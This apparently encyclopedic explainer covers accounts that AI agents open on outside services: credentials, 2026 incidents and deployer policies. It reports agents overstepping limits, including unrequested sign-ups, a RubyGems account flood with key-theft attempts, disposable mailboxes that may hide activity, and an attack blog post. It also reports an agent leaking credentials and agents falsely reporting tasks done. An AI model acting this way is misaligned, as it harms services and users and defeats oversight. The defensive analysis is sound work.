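# Accounts that AI agents open on outside services

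## What an agent-opened account consists of and why it outlasts the task

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal that a person has set. It may run commands on a computer, operate a web browser or exchange data with other programs over the internet. The deployer is the person or organisation that runs the agent and sets its task. Agents often need data, storage or a place to publish from outside websites and companies, called services. Many services require registration, so agents sign up. An agent-opened account is any account, free trial, access key or profile that an agent creates on a service during a task.

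An account that an agent opens exists almost entirely outside the agent, as entries in another company's database, an agreement with that company, and sometimes programs on that company's machines. The deployer can switch off the agent, wipe its computer and delete its code without changing any of these.

Suppose a deployer asks an agent to compare ten years of rainfall in two cities. The agent finds a company that has the figures and sends a request to its API (application programming interface, the address where programs fetch data). The server returns status code 401, which means the request carried no valid login. According to *Agent Registration with Auth.md* (2026), an announcement from WorkOS, which sells login software, the agent then has two poor options. It can give up, or it can ask the user to stop work, open a browser, create an account, generate a key and paste it back.

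The agent can also register through the sign-up page. The usual obstacle is the confirmation email. Nylas sells mailboxes for agents, so an agent can sign up with its own address, open the confirmation message and finish registering without a human inbox. Nylas gives as examples a research agent that needs a developer account on a data source, a testing agent that registers afresh on every run, and a purchasing agent that needs a buyer profile. In the rainfall case, the agent copies its new key, downloads the figures and writes the comparison. The deployer reads it and shuts the agent down, perhaps without learning that a sign-up took place. Agents also sometimes sign up for services the task does not require. *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services* (Smith, 2026) describes an agent that repaired a fault on a man's machine and also enrolled him in Amazon cloud services he had not requested.

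### The parts of an account and who controls them

The core of an account is its record, the entry in the service's database that holds an identifier, a name, a plan and a history of use. The service controls the record, so the account holder, meaning the person or organisation that has the contract with the service, can change or delete it only through whatever settings page or support desk the service provides.

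The account record includes a contact address, usually an email address and sometimes a phone number as well. The service sends confirmation codes, bills and password resets there, so anyone who can read those messages can generally take over the account, even if it is in someone else's name.

The accepted terms make up the contract, and some sign-up routes require a person to accept them. On 30 April 2026 the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare launched a sign-up protocol with the payments company Stripe. PPC Land (2026) reported that an agent can use it to open a Cloudflare account, buy a domain name and put an application online, but a human must still accept Cloudflare's terms. An ordinary web form does not distinguish the agent that ticks the box from the person the terms are supposed to bind.

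A payment method may come next. The payer can cancel a card or lower a limit, but the service decides when to charge. In Stripe Projects, the tool through which agents reach the Cloudflare protocol and more than sixty other providers, the provider receives a payment token instead of the card number. PPC Land reports a default limit of $100 a month per provider. Stripe enforces even a "global" limit separately for each provider, so a $100 limit permits $300 of spending across three providers.

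The last part of an account is its content and running jobs, which include files, posts, databases, and programs running on the service's computers. Stripe's documentation separates the provider account (a customer relationship with, say, a database company) from the resources inside it, such as a particular database with its own credentials. One sign-up can therefore leave several things for somebody to remove.

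### Passwords, keys and tokens

The account holder controls the account through credentials, meaning anything that gives access to it. A password usually opens the settings page, where a person can change the plan, create more credentials or close the account. An API key is a long secret string that a program attaches to each request so that the service can find the account it belongs to. The service usually doesn't check who sent the request, so the key works for anyone who has it, and engineers call such a string a bearer secret. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal to bind agents' keys to hardware, describes what agents hold today as "ambient, exportable, broadly scoped bearer secrets". This means that the secrets are present in the agent's working environment, anyone can copy them to another machine, and they give more access than the task requires.

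OAuth is the standard by which a person lets a program use part of an account without handing over the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defines an access token as a string that represents an authorisation with a specific scope and duration. The service may also issue a refresh token. When the access token expires, the data server rejects it, and the program sends the refresh token to the server that issues tokens to get a new access token. Access can therefore last as long as the refresh token does, even if each access token is short-lived.

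WorkOS's protocol lets each service choose whether to issue short-lived access tokens or API keys, and keys often have no end date. *Keys That Never Die*, an audit of 19 platforms by the security vendor Identra, cites the platforms' own documentation that Amazon's long-term access keys never expire and that Google Cloud's service account keys stay valid by default until someone deletes them.

### Four kinds of account by the name given

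A sign-up form has a box for a name, and what the agent enters there largely settles who can deal with the account later.

The agent may sign up under the user's name or create a new key inside an account the user already has. To the service, either looks like the user's own act. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which writes login standards, points out that services often log an agent's requests exactly as they would log the user's, so the two can't be told apart afterwards. Some users go further and give the agent their password, which security professionals have advised against since passwords began, according to NIST, the US standards institute.

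The agent may enter the name of the deployer's organisation, typically with a work email address. Render, a hosting company, says that an account opened with it through Stripe Projects belongs to the developer, not Stripe. When the account is for work, "the developer" could mean the employee or the employer, and the sign-up form does not always require a choice between them.

An agent may open a persona account, entering its own name or an invented one, with no real person or organisation as the holder. Notte, which sells browser automation, supplies ready-made personas that can pass email and phone confirmation checks.

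A few services now let an agent open an account without giving a name. This unclaimed account has no owner until a person proves control and takes it over. South objects to anonymous registration in a related setting, where agent software registers itself with the servers that supply its tools, because nothing connects the registration to an accountable party.

### What remains when the agent stops

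Stopping an agent means ending its process and often deleting the machine it ran on. Neither step notifies the service. The account record stays in the service's database, a paid plan renews on schedule, and hosted jobs keep running because they run on the service's machines.

Credentials also stay valid after the task ends. GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation* lists the events that end a token on the code-hosting site, including its expiry date, a year without use, its appearance in a public repository, and revocation (making a credential stop working early) by the user, the application's owner or an administrator. The list does not include the end of the program that held the token. GitHub does issue one credential that expires with its task, the token it creates for an automated job on its own platform. It can do this because it runs the job and can tell when it finishes, whereas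 a service cannot tell when an agent on someone else's computer has finished.

Deleting the machine can make matters worse by destroying the deployer's only copy of the password. Notte's software generates a password and stores it in a vault. In its sample task, the agent also creates an API key and returns it in its answer, so the key is kept wherever the deployer stores answers. A deployer without such a vault could lose the password that would have let it close the account properly, while the API key remains in a chat log and still allows use of the account.

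Getting back in then depends mostly on the mailbox, and so on the name the agent gave.

| Name on the account | Where password resets go | Who can get back in after the machine is gone |
|---|---|---|
| The user's | The user's mailbox | The user, if the user knows the account exists |
| The deployer organisation's | A work mailbox | Whoever runs that mailbox, including after an employee leaves |
| The agent's own or an invented one | A mailbox made for the agent | The deployer, unless the mailbox went with the agent |
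| None | Nowhere | Whoever holds the claim link, until it lapses |

An agent-opened account usually outlasts its task, but an unclaimed one can be an exception. *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, by Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque, describes an account that Cloudflare deletes after 60 minutes if nobody claims it, without any action by the deployer.

### Why this matters for stopping an agent

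A deployer who kills an agent's process usually wants to end its effects too. This mostly works if the agent has only read and written files on its own machine. But an agent with accounts elsewhere may have left behind a subscription that keeps billing, a site that keeps publishing or a program that keeps running. Chatterjee and colleagues list agents among the things an agent can deploy on Cloudflare, so the leftover program may itself be an agent, and stopping the first agent does not stop it.

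The harm depends on what the account holds. A free key to rainfall figures only lets someone fetch those figures, while a key to a paid account lets them spend money. *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that attackers stole a key from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and used about $600,000 of credits over weeks without anyone noticing. No agent had opened that account, so the case shows only what can happen when nobody monitors a live key. Spending limits help where they exist, but InfoQ (2026) quoted the programmer Simon Willison's complaint that Cloudflare's service for running code, Workers, still had no hard billing cap.

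A deployer also cannot count on old keys to expire on their own. GitGuardian (2026), which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, retested in January 2026 the credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. Because these credentials had leaked, owners who knew of the leak had more reason than most to revoke them.

A leftover key can also restart a stopped activity. Many agents keep a memory of notes from earlier sessions, which the software feeds into later ones, and a login can stay there for months. Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do with such a login in *Whose Credential Is It?*. They used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users, and replaced the current user's login for one app in the agent's memory with another user's valid login, without marking its owner. All seven models used the stranger's login, in 28 to 33 of 35 runs each, but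 none did so with no memory. The stranger's account was changed in 4 to 15 of each model's runs with that login. The agents seldom checked whose account they had entered. Claude Sonnet 5 opened the profile after such a login in 5 of 116 runs.

So and colleagues designed this test to be risky. The memory text presented the login as the user's own record and invited the agent to use it, and misuse almost vanished when the user's real login was listed beside the stranger's. But an abandoned account comes close to the risky setup, because the memory is likely to contain only one login for that service and nothing about whose it is or whether the task is over. A later agent on a related task would probably log in and continue the work. In the experiment, when each line named the login's owner, misuse fell from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1.

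### What a deployer has to find out

After stopping an agent, a deployer has to find out whether an account exists, which registers of agents do not show. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording each agent's owner, issuer, permitted tools and memory stores, among other things, but does not include accounts the agent has opened elsewhere. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state between sessions, found almost no research on retiring a token once its authority lapses, or on tracing which credential permitted which action.

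A deployer that discovers an account needs to know whose it is, but the name on the sign-up form, the mailbox and the payment card can belong to three different parties.

A working key lets the deployer act in an account but does not by itself give the deployer the right to close the account, especially when it carries a user's name and perhaps the user's own data.

The deployer also has to check that the account is really closed. South distinguishes revoking an agent's access from removing its identity, and warns that a revoked identity can stay registered and remain "a dormant but persistent threat". South is writing about a company's own identity system, but the same problem arises with outside accounts. In Stripe Projects, the command that removes a service shuts down the resource but leaves the keys already written to the developer's disk. The provider account stays linked to the developer's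 Stripe account until someone removes that link separately.

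## Cases from 2026 in which agents opened accounts

The public usually learns of an account opened by an agent only when the account causes trouble or leaves traces that outsiders can read. Both happened in May 2026 at RubyGems, the public registry where Ruby programmers publish packages of reusable code, called gems. Publishing there requires an account.

### RubyGems, May 2026

Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, reconstructed the episode from the packages submitted to RubyGems. They date the earliest package from an OpenAI agent to 5 May and count more than 2,000 submissions on 11 and 12 May. RubyGems stopped letting new users open accounts on 12 May and described the traffic as an ongoing DDoS, a flood of requests that overwhelms a site. It reported the next day that the spam had stopped, and it reopened registration on 16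 May.

The security company Mend noticed the packages within a week of the first one. According to its post *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*, its monitoring tool flagged more than 120 suspicious packages on 11 May. Maciej Mensfeld, who works for Mend and is on the RubyGems security team, removed them. He then investigated how a single actor could publish so much so fast, found a flaw in how RubyGems handled accounts, and prepared a fix. Before the fix went live, thousands of new accounts appeared, each able to hold API keys, and those keys were used to upload tens of thousands more packages. Some of the packages were empty, and others contacted British government websites when installed.

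Mend's staff took this for the work of a human attacker and inferred from the consistent choice of targets that it was planned. Other security companies named the episode the GemStuffer campaign but said they could not see its purpose, since the packages were collecting public council calendars and agenda pages. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* reported that the target appeared to be RubyGems itself rather than its users. According to the September findings, the agents were using the registry to complete web look-up tasks.

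Kitts and colleagues found that the agents also tried to steal other users' API keys, and one agent described the program as a "malicious crawler" in a code comment. RubyGems had to treat the accounts as hostile, however mundane their purpose was.

Three parties have published figures for the flood, and the figures are far apart.

| Who counted | Packages | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Kitts and colleagues | More than 2,000 submitted on 11–12 May, 5 on 26–27 May, 83 on 18 June | No figure |
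| RubyGems | More than 500 removed as malicious | Blocked "the responsible accounts", no figure |
| Mend | More than 120 on 11 May, then tens of thousands within a day | Thousands |

The figures differ partly because they count different things. Kitts and colleagues counted submissions, and RubyGems counted removals. Mend's total includes empty placeholder packages, which RubyGems may have left out of its count of malicious ones, though neither company has said so. Kitts and colleagues used only publicly available packages, so their figure could be an undercount. Mend's "tens of thousands" should be treated with some caution because Mend published it while registration was still closed, in a post that also advertises the product that caught the first batch. But Mend's own engineer was doing the clean-up, which counts in the figure's favor. Anyone trying to close the accounts would need to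 know how many there are, and the only available figure is Mend's "thousands".

The package details suggest a link to OpenAI but don't prove one. Hundreds of package names contain "oai", fifteen packages list "oai" as the author, and one gives a Gmail contact address that begins with "openai". Anyone could have entered these details, and an author field doesn't make OpenAI the account holder. These are therefore best classed as persona accounts whose labels hint at the deployer.

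Kitts and colleagues also ran some of the packages through Pangram, a detector of machine-written text, which rated them as entirely AI-generated. That supports the view that agents wrote them but does not show whose agents they were. Their better evidence is an overlap with a separate incident, in which agents had posted on disused wikis. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, reported that the two groups of agents were trying to access 49 of the same files in June. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, found this overlap the most convincing evidence, because OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own.

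OpenAI then confirmed that its agents were involved at RubyGems too, and described their work as benign. According to Adlam's *RubyGems May Attack*, RubyGems said in its statement of 11 September that it could not establish from its own evidence that the agents were OpenAI's, and that it had found no sign that the attempts to steal keys had succeeded. The two positions are compatible, because RubyGems could see accounts, keys and uploads, while OpenAI held the records that connect an account to a particular agent and task. Kitts and colleagues did not have those records either, and say they do not know why the agents chose this route.

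It is still unclear what OpenAI knew in the four months between the flood and the report. Kitts and colleagues report that it had not told RubyGems. Willison argues that, if so, OpenAI either could not find the episode in its own logs, even after two other incidents had come to light, or knew about it and chose not to get in touch. Willison thinks both are bad. Better records would fix only the first. The episode did leave traces inside the company. The researchers' timeline includes a first message-board post on OpenAI's own Artifactory server, a store for software packages, on 12 May, the day RubyGems closed registration, though it is unclear whether any employee read it at the time.

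RubyGems and its volunteers and partners removed packages, blocked accounts and repaired the account system. More packages still arrived in late May and again on 18 June, when agents uploaded 83 in three hours. Either some accounts had survived the block or agents opened new ones after 16 May. Adlam notes that existing users could publish throughout the pause in sign-ups, so the pause did not stop uploads from accounts that were already open.

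Some packages also contained credentials. Aaron Patterson, a core developer of Ruby, reviewed the code and found that it searched for another user's key and, if it found none, used one embedded in the package. Anyone who downloaded such a package could have copied the embedded key. Other people had independently found the weakness behind the attempted thefts. RubyGems fixed it in July and revoked every key of its older type. Any such key that an agent still held would have stopped working then, and ordinary maintainers had to replace theirs.

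### urlquery and Boomlify, June 2026

The accounts at RubyGems were conspicuous because there were thousands of them. Agents also tried to open small numbers of accounts on services designed for quick, disposable use, and these were much harder to see. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski et al., 2026), written on behalf of the digital forensics company Asymmetric Security, describes a 48-hour search of public records of OpenAI agents' activity between March and September. The search found attempts to register with disposable email services, browser platforms and scanning services.

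One of these was urlquery, a security service that opens a submitted link in a browser and records what happens. Anyone can search its published reports. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) used those reports to trace agent activity back to 6 March and, with less confidence, to November 2025. Most of them work at Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour. They tied part of the activity to the wiki agents through shared targets, tactics and timing. They could examine only public scans, and they warn that they cannot rule out successful hacking attempts made through private ones.

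The private urlquery accounts from June matter more than their number suggests because outsiders cannot search the work done in them. Only the service and the deployer could look at it. Majid and colleagues conclude more generally that some of the agents' tactics erased records or made them inaccessible, so public information alone cannot rule out access to sensitive data.

The contact details were no more durable. One registration used a Gmail address that did not exist. Another trace was a mailbox at Boomlify, a provider of temporary email addresses, set to expire after 48 hours. Password resets for an account tied to the Gmail address would fail from the start, and those for an account tied to the mailbox would fail after two days. If someone later registers the Gmail address, that person will receive the resets. By the time a deployer learns of such an account, the saved password or key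 may be the only way in, which is one reason the order in which the deployer closes things matters.

Public records do not show why the agents chose short-lived mailboxes and private accounts. The choice looks like concealment, and *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) relays a remark to the Financial Times by Pippa Thompson, a founder of Asymmetric Security, that the agents were possibly "deliberately using these tools to cover their tracks". Asymmetric Security's own report treats the intent as unknown, which is the better-supported position. An agent that needs a confirmation email may take a temporary mailbox to hide its activity or because it is the quickest kind to get. The agents' recorded reasoning, which OpenAI holds, might show which explanation is right.

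Press coverage also made the findings sound slightly more definite. Majid and colleagues wrote that agents "attempted to create accounts" across these services, while Smalley wrote that the agents created them. Smalley added that no outside experts had yet confirmed the findings. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was investigating and that much of the activity consisted of "routine research tasks" on publicly available information. In October, then, OpenAI was still investigating what its agents had done in June, and one of the mailboxes had been gone since the summer.

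### Names on DseWiki

The wiki incident involves far more names than either of these cases, but agents used the names to sign messages, so the count does not make it the largest sign-up. DseWiki is a disused German wiki, a website whose pages visitors can edit. Agents used it to leave one another messages about their tasks, which Cable and colleagues date to between 24 May and 22 June. They signed with about 3,700 names they chose themselves, roughly half of which point to OpenAI. On 21 June, one agent calling itself ResearchHelperY asked for exact prescription figures from an Australian health agency and for ways to retrieve them. An administrator later deleted the page, but outside researchers had preserved a copy.

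A name on a post is just text the writer entered. It may not match any record in the site's database, and it comes without a contact address, a password or an agreement with whoever runs the site. Agents can also use several names or share one, so the 3,700 names cannot be used to count accounts or agents. Because there is nothing to log in to or revoke, the most a deployer can do is ask the site's administrator to remove the posts.

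The names helped with attribution because so many of them pointed to OpenAI, and the company's public confirmation then removed most of the doubt. If OpenAI had said nothing, the names would have been suggestive but easy to fake, like the "oai" packages at RubyGems.

OpenAI has since sent notices to more than 100 organisations, and its review of what its agents did covers roughly 50 petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The number of accounts involved can't be worked out from the notices, because an agent can cause problems for a website without registering there. A deployer that kept a register of the accounts its agents had opened could look up which services to contact, whereas OpenAI was searching an enormous archive after the event. OpenAI also did not always disclose incidents promptly after finding them. Smalley reports that OpenAI learned in mid-August that its software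 had breached Australia's Medicare system, and that the public heard of it in September from the prime minister.

### Ordinary deployments

Few deployers run so many agents. Cases involving one person and one agent are smaller and less well documented, and the clean-up is different because there is usually someone to ask about the accounts.

In one case, an agent asked to join DN42, a volunteer network on which hobbyists practise the routing techniques that connect the internet's networks. Newcomers join by requesting an entry in its registry, which is free, but the cloud bill for the episode came to $6,531. The registry's volunteers could reject the request, but that would not have stopped the charges, which came from a different service. The man described earlier, whose agent enrolled him in Amazon cloud services, had the same kind of problem, because the paid account was separate from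 the visible task.

Other agents have opened accounts in their users' names. In February 2026, Agence France-Presse reported on a computer science student whose agent had made him a profile on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners for people. The student had encouraged the agent to explore services built for agents but had not asked for a dating profile, and he felt that it did not show who he really was. The agency also found a profile that used photographs of a Malaysian model, who said she had no agent and did not use dating apps. The student can tell his agent to delete his profile or delete it himself using the agent's login, but the model has no login for the profile with her photographs and can only ask the site to remove it.

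The best-documented persona belongs to an agent called MJ Rathbun, which had a GitHub account and a blog. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python plotting library Matplotlib, described the case in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). After he closed the agent's proposed change to the library's code, the agent published a post on its blog that attacked him by name and accused him of gatekeeping. Shambaugh, the person harmed, noticed the post himself, but he could not tell from the GitHub profile or the blog whom to complain to.

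The operator later came forward anonymously and said that the agent ran on an isolated machine with its own accounts, to keep the operator's personal data out of its reach, and that the operator had not read the post before it was published. This setup protected the operator's privacy, but it also removed the link that would have let Shambaugh find whoever was responsible. It is also unclear whether a person or the agent filled in GitHub's sign-up form, although the agent wrote the posts.

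Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account up as a public record. The account then became inactive. This is the only case here in which the injured party wanted the account kept after the agent was shut down. If the deployer had deleted everything at the first complaint, Shambaugh's evidence would have been destroyed.

### How far these cases represent everyday use

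In nearly all of these cases, someone other than the deployer raised the alarm, such as a security company, independent researchers, or a stranger whose photographs had appeared on a profile. The exception is the student with the dating profile, who raised the alarm himself and whose agent had used his real name. Where agents signed up under invented names, there was only circumstantial evidence of who was responsible until the deployer chose to confirm it. The service or its volunteers then did most of the removal work.

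These features may partly reflect how the cases were found. Outsiders found the agents by searching public records, including package registries, published scan reports, wikis and GitHub. A free trial with a data vendor or a forgotten key at a mapping service leaves no public trace. Accounts of that sort could be far more common than any described here, so agent-opened accounts are probably more numerous, and less often a public nuisance, than these cases suggest.

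OpenAI's agents are also an unusual sample. Kitts and colleagues believe they were internal to the company, and Majid and colleagues suspect that the research tasks were part of an evaluation. Cable and colleagues suggest, without claiming proof, that the agents may have learned to work around access limits during one or more training runs. Thousands of accounts in two days are what one might expect when many copies of a model meet the same obstacle at once. A business with one purchasing agent is more likely to end up like the student or the man with the Amazon services, with a single unrequested account in a familiar name. How often that happens is unknown because the cases include no count of the tasks that ended without a sign-up.

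## Deciding before the task whether an agent may sign up, and in whose name

The student with the dating profile and the man with the Amazon services both learned of an account after an agent had opened it. A deployer can make that less likely by deciding before the task starts whether the agent may sign up and, if so, whose name it should enter.

### Forbid, ask or allow

A deployer can forbid sign-ups, require a person to approve each one, or allow them within limits fixed in advance.

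A ban on sign-ups is the easiest policy to state and to check, because any account the agent opens is a breach. It restricts the agent little when the work involves only sites where the deployer already has accounts. It restricts the agent more in open-ended research, where an agent that meets a login wall has to hand the job back. An instruction alone isn't enough to enforce a ban. More packages from OpenAI's agents reached RubyGems after the registry had blocked accounts, so a deployer shouldn't assume that an agent will give up at the first refusal.

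Asking a person before each sign-up leaves the decision to someone who can read the terms and may know that the organisation already has an account. Early in 2026 it also added little delay, because a person often had to step in anyway. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe a two-week trial that February in which twenty researchers tried to break a group of agents. The team encouraged the agents to set up their own ProtonMail accounts, which took a lot of human help. Now that companies such as Nylas sell mailboxes built for agents, waiting for approval is more often the slowest step. A deployer that runs hundreds of copies of an agent can't answer every request.

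Allowing sign-ups within limits suits registrations that are frequent and predictable, such as a testing agent's, because a reviewer learns little from approving the same form many times. Software has to enforce the limits (which services, what name, how much money, how long), because otherwise the agent has, in effect, unrestricted permission.

A deployer can combine these policies. If it has no experience of what its agents try to join, it is better to start by having them ask, because it can later use their requests to draw up a list of permitted services.

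### What the makers of agents have written

Anthropic has the strictest rule. Its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists creating accounts among the actions its browser agent may not take in any permission mode, whether the agent asks before each action, screens its own actions automatically, or does neither. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* has a shorter list of prohibitions that leaves out account creation. That list is best read as a rough summary, because it also bans entering sensitive data outright, which the permissions guide allows with the user's explicit consent.

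The ban covers a browser tool that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can use. But a coding agent can also register by sending a request from the command line, and the ban does not obviously cover that.

According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the agent "may ask" the user to take over to create an account or accept terms of service, and it "aims to" ask for confirmation before it submits a web form. Google adds that these safeguards do not guarantee protection. Google's rule is firmer when its assistant Gemini Spark works in a remote browser. If a site asks Spark to sign in, the task stops until the user does so.

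OpenAI publishes confirmation rules for developers who build their own browser and desktop agents on its models. None of the rules is specifically about sign-ups, but several apply to them. The agent should ask immediately before submitting anything that represents the user to a third party, and before changing persistent access such as API keys. Contact information counts as sensitive data, and typing it into a form counts as sending it, so the agent needs consent before it enters an email address. It should never invent such data, which would rule out the non-existent Gmail address in the urlquery case. For logging in to a site the user asked to visit, the original request can count as permission.

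The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Computer use* had the same lists. OpenAI's part in the RubyGems flood became public in September, and by December OpenAI had still not added account creation to the lists. The rules are only advice until a developer enforces them in the application, which OpenAI tells developers to do because "the model's request to act is not user permission".

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, ran with network access off by default as of March 2026, according to OpenAI's documentation, and an approval policy determined when it had to ask for permission. A deployer that turns on network access for a task therefore also gives the agent access to sign-up pages. OpenAI also offers dots, assistants in ChatGPT that keep working between conversations. Users define what a dot may do on its own and can set custom rules, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy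 into dots* (2026). Those rules look like the natural place for a sign-up policy. Since 2 December dots can also log in to websites with saved passwords once the user approves. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the dot then stays signed in until the session expires, so one approval can cover a lot of later activity.

Some organisations may already have agents without having chosen a policy. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, dots became available by default in eligible business, university and healthcare workspaces on 18 November 2026 unless an administrator opted out.

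Google and Anthropic both hold the user responsible for what the agent does. For Anthropic, this includes following other websites' terms, along with any limits they set on automated access. A deployer that plans to allow sign-ups therefore has to read each service's terms on automated registration first.

### Choosing the name

The name on the form affects who legally holds the account, but that is a separate matter. In practice, four tests matter most to a deployer.

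| Name on the account | Can the deployer recover it? | Can the service reach someone responsible? | Whose data does the service get? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's | Only with the user's help | Yes, though the user may not know the account exists | The user's name and contact details, perhaps more | Usually the user |
| The deployer organisation's | Yes, through its own mail system | Yes, if someone reads the mailbox | Business details, plus an employee's name if the form demands one | The organisation |
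| The agent's own or an invented one | Only while somebody controls the agent's mailbox | Usually not | Little, unless a payment card identifies the payer | Whoever owns the card the agent used |
| None | Only with the claim link, before it lapses | No, until someone claims the account | Almost none | Usually nobody, until someone claims it |

Opening the account in the organisation's name works best for recovery, contact and billing. The user's name makes sense when the user will keep the account, as with a hotel loyalty scheme, or when a person deploys an agent for private use and has no organisation to name. An unclaimed account suits a short test if nobody will need the account afterwards.

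A persona protects the user's privacy, as it did for MJ Rathbun's operator, but an address on a mail domain the deployer controls gives most of the same protection. The agent can sign up with the organisation's name and an address made for the task, without exposing any employee's personal mailbox.

The name and email address on an account need to belong to the same party. The mathematician Hannah Fry and two colleagues built an agent called Cass. As de Boer reports in *AI Agent Gets Credit Card Access, Immediately Leaks Passwords, Fails Spectacularly*, Cass wrote to a local council about a pothole under Fry's real name but from its own email address, without permission. On a sign-up form, that combination would expose the user's identity and send the service's messages to an inbox the user might never check.

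### A set-up that keeps accounts findable

The deployer first registers a domain for email, or sets aside part of one it owns, and creates a separate address for each task. It can then tell from the address on a message which task led to the account, even if the agent recorded nothing. The agent gets access only to its own task's address, and only during the task, because an agent that could read mail for the whole domain could request and open a password reset for any account registered there. The addresses must keep receiving mail after the agent stops, and the deployer must keep renewing the domain, since anyone who bought it after it lapsed would receive the resets.

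An agent shouldn't be the only one in charge of the mailbox it uses to open accounts. In a trial run by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher who was not the agent's owner asked an agent to keep a secret and later to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed resetting its whole mail account and asked for confirmation. The same researcher confirmed, and the agent lost access to its mail. If a deployer could have reached that mailbox only through the agent, the deployer would also have lost access to the confirmation messages for every account opened with it.

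Passwords and keys belong in a vault, a program that stores them in encrypted form. The agent can add entries, but a person administers the vault, so the agent cannot delete entries or lock the deployer out. Ideally, it cannot read them back either. Anthropic says that with 1Password, the vault fills in the login directly and the password stays out of the model's context. New API keys are harder to protect because many services show a key only once, on a web page, and the agent may have to read the page to copy it. To avoid this, a sign-up tool can capture the key and attach it to the agent's later requests.

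Cass could read stored credentials. According to de Boer, Fry phoned the agent from another number, posing as a man called George, and got it to hand over API keys, usernames, passwords and entire chat histories. The agent put them in a WhatsApp group and on a public website, despite explicit instructions never to share them. Preventing an agent from reading stored credentials would prevent this kind of leak.

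*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes a stricter goal called zero standing privilege, in which an agent holds no credentials between tasks and loses its access as soon as a task ends. A vault can achieve this on the deployer's side by refusing to release a key after the end date, but the key still works at the service.

For payment, the deployer can issue a virtual card, a card number made for one purpose, with a spending cap and an end date. One card per account works better than one per agent, because the deployer can then tell which account each charge came from. If the card closes before a free trial turns into a paid plan, the first renewal fails, but the account stays open and the service may still claim the money. The cap also doesn't limit costs billed elsewhere. Cass spent more than $100 on model usage in a failed attempt to buy 50 paperclips, and a limit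 on its shopping card wouldn't have stopped that unless the model provider billed the same card.

The last part is a list of services on which the agent may register. OpenAI advises developers to keep an allow list of sites and actions and to block everything else, and Anthropic lets administrators restrict its browser agent to approved sites. A list of approved sites is too broad for sign-ups, since an agent may need to read a hundred websites but register on only two. The deployer needs a separate, shorter list for sign-ups, which can also include the permitted plan and the name to use.

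### The account register

Kurtz and Krawiecka claim that most organisations cannot say what their AI systems can access or who is responsible when they cause harm. A register of agent-opened accounts gives an organisation both pieces of information for outside services. It lists where passwords and keys are stored in the vault, but not the passwords and keys themselves, so that many people can consult it safely.

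This invented entry covers the rainfall task. The vendor offers a 14-day trial that turns into a paid plan on 16 December.

| Field | Example | Written |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number and status | 0212, pending | Before sign-up |
| Task and agent | Compare ten years of rainfall in two cities; research agent 3 | Before |
| Owner | J. Marsh, research team | Before |
| Service | A weather data vendor, developer trial | Before |
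| Purpose | Vendor releases no figures without a key; the register shows no existing account | Before |
| Name on the account | The organisation's | Before |
| Contact address | task-0212, on the deployer's agent mail domain | Before |
| Terms | Version of 1 October 2026, accepted by J. Marsh | Before |
| Payment | Virtual card, $25 cap, closes 15 December 2026 | Before |
| End date | 9 December 2026 | Before |
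| Opened | 2 December 2026, customer number 88135 | After |
| Credentials | One password and one API key, vault entry 0212; the key has no expiry date | After |
| Created inside the account | Nothing | After, and whenever it changes |
| Closure | Blank until someone closes the account, then the date and the vendor's confirmation | At the end |

The account's owner should be a person who will still be there when the task is over. On the end date, 9 December, J. Marsh either closes the account or writes down a reason to keep it.

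### Writing the entry before the form goes in

The agent, or the software around it, must write the register entry before it submits the sign-up form. Databases likewise log a change before making it, so that a crash cannot leave a change with no record. If the agent crashes after writing the entry but before signing up, the register lists an account that doesn't exist, which someone can check in a few minutes. If the agent signs up first and crashes before writing the entry, it leaves an account that nobody knows about.

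An instruction to the agent is a weak way to enforce this. A deployer can instead make a sign-up tool the only route to registration:

1. The agent gives the tool the name of the service, the task and the reason for signing up.
2. The tool checks the permitted list and looks for an existing account in the register. If the service is not on the list, it refuses or asks a person.
3. The tool writes a pending entry, then creates the address, password and card.
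4. The tool submits the form, or lets the agent submit it with exactly those details.
5. The tool waits for the confirmation message, saves the credentials in the vault and changes the entry to open. If no confirmation arrives, it marks the entry for a person to check.

OpenAI publishes sample code that shows how the check before submission could work. A model fills in a form for a visitor's badge, and a function checks each action before it runs. The function lets the model type the name Mira in one box and click one button, and refuses everything else. A deployer could write a similar function that allows a sign-up only when the service and email address match a pending entry. The check should run again at the moment of the click, as in another OpenAI sample, because the page may have changed since the approval.

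Agents that write and run their own code need further controls. A script can fill in and submit a form in one step, so OpenAI tells developers to build permissions into the functions the script calls and the environment where it runs. If the script can also open its own internet connection, it can bypass those functions, and only network rules will stop it.

The tool should base the entry's status on the service's reply, not on the agent's account. In several cases described by Shapira and colleagues, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed they had not.

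### How these measures fail

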